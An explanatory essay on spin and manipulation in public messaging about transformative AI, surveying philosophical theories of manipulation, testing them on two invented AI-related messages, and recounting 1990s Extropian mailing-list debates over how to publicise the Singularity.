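# Persuading the public about transformative AI without manipulation, and the ethics of spun presentations

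## What a spun presentation is and why AI invites it

A spun presentation is a message made of statements the speaker believes but has selected, ordered and toned to produce a chosen reaction. Press officers write such messages every day. The practice raises a harder problem in public discussion of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect this technology want the public to believe them. Some hope that governments will slow it down, and others hope that governments will leave it alone. For both groups, the most persuasive message is often not the most complete one.

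### What the messages are about

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by its effects, whether or not it resembles a human mind. A system would probably qualify if it could do all the work human scientists would do to develop a world-changing invention, or if it could do, at similar cost, the work that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. AI used for surveillance or weapons could also qualify if it changed the world enough. Because a transformative system might excel in a few fields and be useless in the rest, the term is looser than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) or "superintelligence" (an intellect far better than people at nearly everything).

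Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter even this careful definition imagine something much too small, partly because they have already heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the world wars. So a speaker can use an accurate phrase, without any spin, and still give listeners the wrong idea.

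"Singularity" is an older and more dramatic word. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, used it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* for the moment when technology creates intelligence greater than human, after which he expected progress to move beyond human understanding. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. Enthusiasts used the word for both the creation of such intelligence and the upheaval that would follow. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, used "Singularitarian" for someone who thinks this outcome is desirable and works to bring it about. He and his fellow advocates argued among themselves for years about how to present the idea to the public.

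An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. Surveys of experts often cover both outcomes in a single question.

### Framing and spin

Framing means presenting a matter so that some aspects weigh more than others in the audience's judgement. Communication researchers commonly start from Entman's (1993) account in *Framing*, in which a speaker selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame contains a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy, though many frames contain only some of these.

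Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would kill 600 and offered two programmes against it. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described by deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 22% chose the certain option. A speaker has to use some wording, so framing cannot be an offence in itself. Entman adds that frames work as much by what they omit as by what they include, and that omissions most affect people who know little about the alternatives.

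Spin is framing with a purpose. Manson, in *The Ethics of Spin*, calls it "truthful but managed communication". In the paper's example, official figures show assault up by 2%, rape and murder down by 2%, most crimes down by at least 5%, and crime overall down by 1%. From these same figures, the government's press officer announces that the country is winning the war against crime, while the opposition's announces that the streets are not safe and that the government does nothing about the rise in violent crime.

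Manson then asks how the government's line came about. In one version, an official reads the figures, honestly concludes that things are going well, and says so. In another, two officials look for good news because an election is near, find some, and drop the word "overall" to keep things vague. The public hears much the same sentence either way, but only the two officials are spinning, because they hold one reading of the figures and present another. Manson (2012), in *Making Sense of Spin*, treats this gap between the private and public readings as part of what spin is. On that view, an enthusiast who sees only cures in AI's future, and says so, is partial and perhaps foolish but is not spinning. A campaigner who privately puts the odds of disaster at one in ten is spinning if they look for words that will make an audience forget the nine-in-ten chance of avoiding it.

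### Lies, misleading truths, selections and simplifications

All spin leaves something out, but so does all speech, and some omissions are much worse than others.

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when she tells someone else something she believes is false, intending them to believe it. An executive who expects a product to fail its safety tests but tells reporters it will pass has lied, even if it does pass.

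A palter is a true statement used to deceive, as a lie would. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a distinct form of deception because the speaker actively uses a true statement to create a false belief. Deception, then, is intentionally causing a false belief, whether or not the statements that cause it are true.

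In a one-sided selection, the speaker gives true points for one view and withholds true points against it. Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position, but she withholds them because she thinks that reaction would be mistaken. Anna has not lied on the traditional definition, which requires a statement, although some writers would widen it to cover silence meant to deceive. She also isn't trying to give Bob a false belief, since she thinks she is protecting him from one.

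A plain simplification leaves out detail to be brief. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review, explains that deep learning trains AI models to learn from examples. Someone who later reads about layers and connection strengths can add to this explanation without having to correct it. The short version also doesn't push readers towards any opinion about AI.

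These categories are not sharply separated. The earlier announcement that crime has fallen is a misleading truth if the press officer wants voters to believe that every kind of crime has fallen. If he only wants them to feel better about the government, Manson would call it insincere but not deceptive. The words are the same in both cases, and the audience can't see his intention. Most spun presentations are one-sided selections, and it takes very little to make one deceitful.

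### Why AI is so easy to spin

A speaker who exaggerates about AI in 2040 can expect no decisive correction before then, because listeners can't look up the future as they can look up crime figures. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen no data or arguments that should give anyone confidence about when transformative AI will arrive. He nevertheless put the chance of its arriving within twenty years at 10% or more, based on many undocumented conversations, and admitted that he could not hope to convince readers on that basis. Readers have to take even a forecast this candid on trust. The period in which Vinge predicted the Singularity would arrive has still not ended, thirty-three years after he made the prediction. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on risks from future capabilities as coming from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

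The claims also sound like science fiction, and some of them developed there. Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the concrete impact of the idea. Speakers who expect ridicule have a reason to cut the strangest parts of what they believe, even when they think those parts matter most. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* adds the opposite worry, that readers will take the whole picture seriously and panic. He called this reaction future shock, meaning the alarm or disorientation people feel when they encounter a radical picture of future technology. He also complained that a magazine article seldom has room for all the objections to a theory that a scientist is supposed to mention.

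Experts also disagree so widely about the risk that anybody who wants one to support a particular conclusion can find one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe: 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, 46% from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero, according to Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because many of these people give no time limit, and some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of power.

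Both sides of the debate over AI risk can cite the same survey. Field questioned 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Of the whole group, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. A campaigner could quote the 77% and an industry lobbyist the 43%, and both would be accurate. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. This overlap is arguably the most interesting result, but it is no use to either side. Either side would also leave out, before anything else, the caveat that only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied.

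Finally, the speaker thinks a great deal depends on how the public reacts. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. Someone who fears the technology thinks every month of public indifference brings disaster closer, while someone who expects cures from it thinks every month of public fear means more deaths. Each also knows that the other is talking to the public. Manson points out that a press officer who keeps quiet gives the opposition the advantage, and a speaker on AI who would prefer to give the full picture can reason the same way.

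### Two invented messages

Two sentences show the difficulty on a small scale. Both are inventions, and no real campaigner or executive wrote them. One is a warning:

> AI companies are building systems they cannot control, and leading experts say it could kill everyone.

The other is a promise:

> AI will cure most diseases within a decade if regulators stay out of the way.

Someone who gives the warning does not say how likely the disaster is, when it might come, or which experts expect it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a question from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so at least half of the researchers said 5% or less, and a minority with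 much higher figures pulled the average up. Because the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, neither number is an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. The word "could" is accurate if the probability is 5%, but it would be just as accurate at 0.05%. Many people would find 5% alarming enough, though, so it isn't obvious that a warning with these details would persuade fewer of them.

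The words "cannot control" are also ambiguous. They might mean that developers cannot yet make their systems reliable enough for many high-stakes uses, which Bengio and colleagues confirm. They might also mean that the systems will permanently escape human control. On evidence from before December 2025, the same experts judged that AI systems lacked the abilities to do that but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Such judgements go out of date quickly in this field. A listener who hears only the warning can't tell which meaning she has accepted, and she hears nothing about how AI might benefit her.

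The promise also leaves things out. By saying "will", the speaker presents a forecast as a fact, and he doesn't say who made the forecast, what counts as a cure, or why a decade should be enough. Bengio and colleagues agree that AI is already useful in health care and scientific research, though very unevenly around the world, but they think it plausible that progress up to 2030 could stall, continue or speed up dramatically. The boldest part of the promise is the condition at the end, where the speaker assumes, without offering evidence, that regulators are what keeps cures from patients. He leaves out the harms that regulators exist to prevent, and Bengio and colleagues' argument that unmanaged risks destroy trust and slow the adoption of AI. He could fairly reply that they also warn against acting too early.

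In Entman's terms, the warning presents loss of control as the problem and the companies as its cause, and leaves the audience to supply the remedy. The promise presents disease as the problem and regulators as the obstacle, so the audience hears an argument about AI policy as an argument about medicine. A sincere person could say either sentence without lying. Whether either is manipulative depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute.

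Anyone who addresses the public has to leave out nearly everything, and few people speak about AI without hoping for some reaction. Can a message be designed to persuade and still leave the audience's judgement intact?

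## What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on a definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, since revised), begins with Irving, who has given Tonya his reasons for changing her plans but hasn't persuaded her. He might then exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, nag her, make her feel guilty, or play on one of her fears about her own plan. People call all these tactics manipulative, yet it is hard to see what they have in common. For instance, Tonya may never notice the exaggeration, though she will certainly notice the nagging.

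When Irving gave his reasons, he was using rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind with reasons and evidence that they can assess. Threatening to hurt her would have been coercion. Manipulation can't simply be every other kind of influence. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer little evidence of what he will be like at work and doesn't force anyone to hire him, but few people would call him a manipulator. A good definition has to count Irving as a manipulator but not the candidate.

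### Getting round reason

Gorin (2014) reports in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that the dominant view among philosophers is that manipulators either bypass a person's reason or subvert it. Very little real influence bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine, with a flashed message to drink Coke sending viewers to the fridge without a moment's thought, but it probably doesn't work that way. Gorin describes a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. He is plausibly manipulating these voters, yet he depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer that he is like them and that this is a reason to vote for him.

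Subverting reason means making it work badly. In another of Gorin's cases, officials want a law that will strengthen their hold on power. They spread frightening statements through a compliant press and then present the law as a security measure. Frightened citizens give safety too much weight, and the law passes with little opposition.

Gorin thinks this view still misses some manipulators. In his example, Jacques believes in God but has concluded that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James has not clouded his cousin's judgement or exploited any bias, and Jacques has reasoned correctly from his own beliefs.

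A critic could say that James is guilty of something much worse than manipulation, and that our judgment of him comes mostly from the horror of the plot. But anyone who agrees that James manipulates Jacques has to accept that a person can manipulate someone using only good arguments. The critic could object that Jacques's reason failed after all, since he had no real reason to die. Defending that objection requires a theory of which reasons are real, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight different notions of reason that a theorist might have in mind.

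The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more flexible definition, which the philosopher Michael Klenk discusses in *(Online) Manipulation*. For Sunstein, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, which suits cases of framing. Suppose a surgeon tells his patient that 90% of patients survive an operation, because hearing that 10% die might put her off. He has given her something to think about, but he is also relying on the framing to sway her.

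Klenk objects that many innocent influences are not meant to engage reflection. Someone who shouts "Duck!" at a person about to walk into a beam does not want that person to deliberate. Sunstein could answer that no reflection is needed in that case, but then "sufficiently" depends on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. The vagueness matters less for Sunstein's own purpose, because he proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough to pick out the forms that governments should regulate.

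### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) starts from the experience of feeling "played". It argues that we usually know when someone is persuading or coercing us, but learn about manipulation afterwards, if at all. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying. A nutrition label isn't covert, because shoppers can see it and use it in their reasoning. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food at eye level is plausibly influencing diners covertly, although the benefit to them might still justify it.

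Some manipulation happens in full view, which is a difficulty for this account. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice plans a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous, and all weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she feels terribly guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds the case of a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to make her angry, but gets angrier anyway.

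Susser and colleagues suspect that most such people are trying to hide their strategy and failing, but nothing in Janice's story suggests that her father meant to hide anything. Susser and colleagues also say that once the target knows about an influence, she can take it into account when deciding what to do. That doesn't seem true of Klenk's Twitter user, whose knowledge doesn't protect her.

Klenk's other objection is less convincing. He says that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, so victims who fail to see through it may share the blame. But Susser and colleagues write that *attempted* covertness is what matters. They require success only for someone to count as having been manipulated, so a manipulator whose victim sees through the trick has still tried to manipulate.

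It isn't obvious what has to be hidden for a public message to be manipulative. Readers of an advertisement know that somebody wants something from them, but they usually don't know which facts the advertiser considered and dropped, or how the advertiser privately interprets the evidence. Manson's press officers relied on that ignorance.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone operating another person's psychological levers. There are three of them, belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting:

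- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to the matter at hand.
- Desires should match what a person believes she has most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation, and should make its features stand out in proportion to their importance.

Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone away from these ideals. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello into believing that Desdemona has been unfaithful, treating a misplaced handkerchief as evidence, and feeling a jealousy that nothing justifies. Manipulation doesn't require a lie, however. Noggle also imagines Jack, who is arguing with Jill about whose family to visit for the holidays. He reminds her that her employer may be planning layoffs, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

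An advantage of this theory is that it does not condemn emotional appeals as such. If a speaker describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves, the speaker moves the listener towards the ideal. The same description would be manipulative if the speaker used it to distract the listener from something that mattered more.

People disagree about which emotions suit which situations, so Noggle has to choose whose standards count, and he chooses the speaker's. On his view, speakers manipulate when they lead others away from what the speakers themselves take to be the ideal, just as people lie when they say what they believe to be false, even if it is true. This standard lets speakers know whether they are manipulating, but it also means that a sincere speaker cannot manipulate. Noggle accepts that a racist who sincerely tries to spread racial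 fear is not manipulating anybody, though he may be doing something worse. He says the same about a sincere advertiser, though he questions whether any exist.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, makes this point with the example of Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. He flatters, frightens and deceives people to bring them into that state. Under Noggle's definition he never manipulates anybody, because he never leads them away from what he considers ideal for them. Egon is an extreme case, but Werner's worry extends to ordinary self-serving bias. The more a speaker confuses what is good for the audience with what is good for himself, the less often the definition counts him as manipulative, though most people would expect the opposite.

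Werner also thinks that the theory gives a conscientious speaker too little guidance. Suppose a campaigner finds even a small risk from AI terrifying and is addressing people who are much more comfortable with risk. She has to decide whether the ideal amount of fear for them is the amount that fits her values or theirs. If she uses only her own values, she hasn't really asked what is ideal for them, but if she uses only theirs, the standard is no longer hers. Werner reports that Noggle has since suggested judging a person's guilt by that person's own standards and questions of public policy by objective ones. This seems sensible for public messages, though it leaves two definitions instead of one.

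### Pressure short of coercion

Trickery and concealment don't explain what is wrong with nagging. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times in a week makes it tiring for his parents to refuse, but he doesn't mislead them about anything.

Some philosophers place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion on a scale of pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's work on medical consent. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it, but he agrees because he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. This falls short of coercion because refusing would have been awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so.

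Pressure can't be a complete definition of manipulation, because Iago puts no pressure on Othello. Most defenders of the idea claim only that some manipulation is pressure. Even that may be too broad, since a shop that ends its sale on Friday pressures customers without necessarily manipulating them. The philosopher Joel Rudinow narrowed the idea by requiring that the manipulator play on some supposed weakness in the target. His definition counts either this or deception as manipulation, which covers far more cases but doesn't explain why the two belong together. Noggle's recent answer is that both cause mistakes. Trickery gives people faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. But pressure probably doesn't always work like that, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have judged well.

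Public speakers rarely have this kind of hold over their listeners, but they can use the hold that other people have, for example by suggesting that nobody respectable disagrees with them.

### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for doing so. Even if such reasons exist and the manipulator knows them, the influence is still manipulative if the aim of revealing them did not help determine the method.

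Klenk first called this "careless" influence. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, prefers "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and a manipulator may plan with great care. His most instructive example, borrowed from Gorin, is a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she has calculated that they will win the election, and who would have used slogans if those had worked better. Klenk considers her manipulative even though her speeches might be identical to an honest rival's. Others will find this hard to accept, since the voters have received what they should want from a politician. The best reply may be that voters can't rely on her to offer rational arguments next time.

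The theory also applies to much of ordinary life. A parent might get a small child into bed by turning it into a race, without thinking about showing the child why sleep matters. Klenk agrees that this is manipulation but thinks it is often permissible, since he treats the word as morally neutral. He also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. As a result, knowing that a message is manipulative in Klenk's sense is not enough to decide whether to object to it.

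He suggests a useful comparison, though he says the idea is preliminary and needs more work. It is between the method a speaker chose and the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to show the audience the reasons. A wider gap would presumably strengthen the case that the speaker was indifferent.

### True messages and unintended manipulation

Almost all of these philosophers accept that a message can be both true and manipulative. Gorin's clearest example is a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment. The doctor expects her to die within six months from other causes and has already decided not to provide it. To avoid hurting her, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, and leaves her to work out that 90% do. She decides the treatment is too risky. Noggle's example is a charity that does collect for a good cause but doesn't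 mention how much of the money goes to salaries and fund-raising.

In *A Rational Argument*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a campaign manager who wants to build an impeccably rational case for a mayoral candidate using only true, relevant facts. Yudkowsky tells him this is impossible because the manager chose the conclusion before looking at the facts. That claim is about rationality, and it doesn't follow that the manager is manipulating voters, who know what campaign managers do and can discount what he says. They would have no such reason to discount a speaker who filtered the evidence in the same way while posing as a neutral guide.

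Philosophers agree less about whether manipulation requires intention. Noggle thinks the manipulator must intend to lead someone astray. For the philosopher Marcia Baron, it is enough that he aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it, and he needn't realise that he has this aim. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and that is plausibly their purpose, but she has never consciously intended it. Klenk doesn't require conscious intention at all. A video site's "watch next" feature is there to keep people watching, and its recommendations aren't explained by whether they reveal reasons to viewers, so it can manipulate them even if no designer intended it to.

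Whether manipulation requires intent matters for organisations that test their messages. A charity might publish whichever of twenty headlines attracts the most donations, and that headline could exploit a fear that no one on the staff had thought about. On Noggle's account, nobody has manipulated the donors. Baron could call the staff reckless, and Klenk would count the headline as manipulative regardless of anyone's state of mind.

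### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Most philosophers regard deception as one kind of manipulation. The case of Janice's father shows that there are others, since he doesn't need her to believe anything false. Lying is also distinct from deception. Krstić imagines Pinocchio telling the police that a man called Tony is not in his house, while Tony is inside. Pinocchio knows that his nose will grow when he lies, and wants the police to infer from it that Tony is there. He seems to be lying, but he isn't trying to deceive them.

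Many people believe that it is better to mislead with a true statement than to lie, and press officers have an interest in agreeing. One argument for this view starts from a claim by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, cited by Noggle, that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises to believe it. A liar breaks a promise that someone who misleads with the truth keeps. Noggle doubts that strangers have made each other a similar promise not to manipulate, because they could rarely tell whether anyone had broken it.

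The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues, against the common view, that misleading is, other things being equal, no better than lying. If an executive's new AI system has failed half of its safety tests and he says "It passed every test", he lies. If the company has published only the tests the system passed, he can truthfully say "It passed every test we have published". A customer who relies on him and comes to harm seems to have as much reason to be angry about the second sentence as about the first. He wants her to believe the same falsehood in both cases, and he chooses the true sentence because it is a safer way to achieve that.

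Saul's view seems right about cases like this one, where the speaker is trying to create a specific false belief. Noggle's theory supports it, since both sentences are attempts to lead the customer away from the truth. If Fried is correct, the lie involves an additional wrong. In public debate, however, misleading has its own drawback, because the executive can say that people misunderstood him, whereas a journalist who catches him in a lie can quote him.

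### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Suppose that Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is an interrogator who can find it only by playing on her guilt. Few philosophers would tell him not to. Some conclude that manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. On this view, Irving should prefer an honest method if he has one. Others call it "prima facie" wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it which some situations remove entirely. Baron combines these views. A playwright who works on an audience's emotions does nothing wrong, and neither does a footballer who fakes a pass. Outside such exceptions, manipulation is wrong to some degree, but strong enough reasons can justify it.

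Shlomo Cohen, who has written a recent book on the subject, thinks it is a mistake even to presume that manipulation is bad. He counts as manipulation many of the small tricks people use to calm each other's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. This is partly a dispute about how widely to use the word. Someone with a narrower definition can agree that the tricks are harmless but deny that they are manipulation.

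It is also unclear why manipulation is wrong. Harm to the target can't be the whole explanation, because people object to manipulation that is meant to help them. This matters for messages about AI, because the people who send them generally believe they are helping the audience. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation threatens autonomy, a person's ability to decide for herself how to live. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that people can be fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, so any claim that they lose autonomy needs empirical testing. Noggle holds that manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect people as rational and moral agents. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so a defender of her view has to find such a right in every case of wrongful manipulation.

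Most of these views are consistent with a presumption against manipulation, under which a speaker who manipulates must justify doing so. This leaves open whether the stakes of AI could ever be high enough to justify it.

### The warning and the promise

The two invented messages from the previous section can serve as test cases for each account: the warning about AI systems that companies cannot control, and the promise of cures if regulators stay out of the way. Suppose a campaigner gives the warning and an executive makes the promise. Both believe what they say and think the feeling it raises is justified. Both chose their wording because it persuaded more people in a trial than any of nineteen other versions. The audience knows who they are and what policy they want, but not about the trial.

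| Account | Is the warning manipulative? | Is the promise manipulative? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Only if fear stops listeners from weighing the odds | Only if hope stops listeners from asking what regulators prevent |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Somewhat: it gives no odds and no date | Rather more: it presents a forecast as a fact |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if she relies on listeners missing the two meanings of "cannot control" | Yes, if he relies on listeners not noticing that he has turned regulation into a question about illness |
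| Leading astray (Noggle) | No, unless she thinks the odds she left out are relevant | No, unless he thinks the doubts he left out are relevant |
| Pressure | No: she describes a danger but threatens nobody | No, unless his company would itself withhold cures |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Yes |

Noggle and Klenk disagree most sharply, and their disagreement depends on facts that listeners can't see. If the campaigner thinks people ought to know how low many researchers put the odds, but leaves this out because it would calm them down, Noggle would now call her message manipulative. If she first discarded every version that obscured the reasons for concern and ran her trial only on the rest, Klenk probably would no longer call it manipulative. If the executive privately expects the cures to take thirty years, he is lying, and his promise is manipulative for Noggle and for Susser and colleagues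 as well.

### Sorting the persuasion of AI models

AI researchers have borrowed these distinctions to study what language models say to their users. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Google, divides persuasive outputs into two kinds. Rationally persuasive outputs offer relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresent information, in ways likely to damage the quality or independence of someone's decisions. Both definitions refer to likely effects, so researchers can apply them without settling whether a model has intentions.

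The researchers want to use the distinction to detect manipulative text and to steer models away from it. They admit the distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the same conversation often contains both kinds of persuasion. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session. Jones and Bergen (2024) adopt a similar scheme in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, and give the selective use of facts to support a conclusion as an example of a case where the line is unclear.

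### Questions that survive the disagreement

Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often less important to define manipulation than to identify what people are objecting to in a particular influence, and then to ask whether it really is a problem. The accounts above conflict as definitions, but most of them give some weight to the same four questions:

- **What will the audience come to believe, and does the speaker believe it?** Intentionally causing a false belief is manipulative on most accounts, even if every sentence is true.
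- **Does the emotion fit the facts?** Fear and hope are legitimate when the facts warrant them and when they direct attention to something that matters for the decision.
- **Would the message still work if the audience could see how it works?** This means knowing what the speaker left out and why the speaker chose these words. The publicity test and Yudkowsky's rule of invariance under the whole story are two attempts to make the question precise.
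- **Did the speaker care about anything besides the effect?** A speaker who would have rejected a more persuasive version because it hid the reasons has a good answer to Klenk, and usually to Noggle too.

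## How Singularity advocates argued about publicity, 1996 to 2007

The people who first tried to publicise the Singularity planned their publicity on mailing lists whose archives are still online. There they explained why they chose one wording over another, which press officers rarely do in public. Their posts also show which feelings they hoped to raise in readers and what they meant to leave out. Other list members often objected.

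The argument about publicity began on the Extropians mailing list. Max More and Tom Bell had formed the Extropy Institute in 1990 to bring people together around emerging technologies and longer lives, according to the institute's *Support our future* (2006). Most Extropians were libertarians and also transhumanists, meaning that they wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent members. It also finds that the list had covered much of today's debate about AI and existential risk by 1996. Yudkowsky was seventeen in the autumn of that year, so it would be unfair to hold him now to everything he wrote then.

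### The form letter

Late in 1996, a member of the list wanted to find the people best at spreading the group's ideas and use them to start a "raging brushfire". On 30 November, Yudkowsky (1996) suggested in *Extropian Form Letter* building a shared outline for an article introducing newcomers to the Singularity. Any member could then write it up and publish it, so it would appear in many places "with multiple spins". He wanted to promote the Singularity rather than the wider Extropian philosophy because the Singularity was a smaller idea and easier to remember.

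His working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." He explained that the end of history would grab attention, the date would make the subject seem urgent, and "If We're Smart Enough" would separate the article from religious prophecy and from "tired doomsday memes" such as the greenhouse effect. The Extropians constantly used the word "meme", which means an idea that spreads from mind to mind. Fifteen points followed, starting with the growth of computing power, moving on to nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and the amplification of intelligence, and finishing with the announcement that history was about to end.

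Hal Finney (1996) replied four hours later and questioned whether the outline's claims were true. He thought that AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s, and that uploading, or transferring a person's mind to a computer, would need breakthroughs in many fields at once. He also thought nanotechnology faced a basic obstacle, because it is very hard to build an assembler without already having one. He allowed that 2025 might be an effective date for dramatic purposes, but said that nobody could give an accurate timeline.

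Yudkowsky replied that he knew all this, had discussed it on his web page, and wanted help with packaging, not a discussion. "We are not debating!" he wrote. The sole goal was that the idea should "infect a majority of the human race ASAP". He thought the changes might quite possibly come before the turn of the century, so 2025 was hardly a considered forecast. The only reason he had given for it was its effect on readers. He had published his earlier guess, but someone who saw only the letter wouldn't have known that. The year 2025 has since passed without history ending, but readers of the letter would have had to wait twenty-nine years to find that out.

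He then explained each of the fifteen points, mostly by describing the effect it would have on readers. Kennita Watson (1996), a technical writer who had run for office several times as a Libertarian, went through his explanations one by one.

| Point in the outline | Yudkowsky's reason for it | Watson's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some people expect doomsday | It is the instinctive reaction and could be true; a threat catches attention | Describe three camps and put this one in the middle, where it has least advantage |
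| Others look forward to uploading | It makes the Singularity attractive and helps to prevent federal bans on nanotechnology | She likes having a body, and uploading doesn't attract her |
| Nanotechnology replaces the economy | It shows readers that human society will be replaced | Write "transforms"; nobody can show what lies beyond the Singularity |
| "Gray goo", a nanotechnological accident, could destroy the planet | The reader has a right to know, and the threat can grab attention | Leave it out: "Alarmism is for missionaries" |
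| The Singularity gives life an interim meaning | A new meme takes hold when older ones depend on it | Explain how it will enrich people's lives |
| History is about to end | This is the meme that should spread | It will sound like a crackpot's placard, and might provoke some group to mass murder |

Watson's advice did not consistently favor honesty. Yudkowsky mentioned what readers are owed in only one of his fifteen explanations, the one on gray goo, and she told him to cut the point. Her version would have frightened people less but told them less. Neither had tested anything on readers, so both were guessing how the public would feel.

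### Objections from truth, and from who is listening

The member who posted as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) and signed as Damien R. Sullivan asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to reach the masses or sophisticated technical people. He had read that the target was a majority of the human race, and he wondered how peasants in Bangladesh and Africa would respond to the package. He also doubted that endless growth in computer power would convince anyone who thought about it. Yudkowsky answered in capital letters that this was "memetic engineering", not philosophy.

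Sullivan (1996) made three arguments. He wrote that the people most worth reaching are the most likely to think about what they read, and if they catch the author stretching a trend too far, they will distrust everything else he says. He also admitted to "a low-level bias toward truth and honesty", and added that lying is best done for material gain and among people who aren't intellectuals, and that neither condition applied here. His third argument was that the message might affect who brought the Singularity about. He expected to die or live under tight control if Nazi scientists or paranoid survivalists triggered it, but thought he might survive if nice people did.

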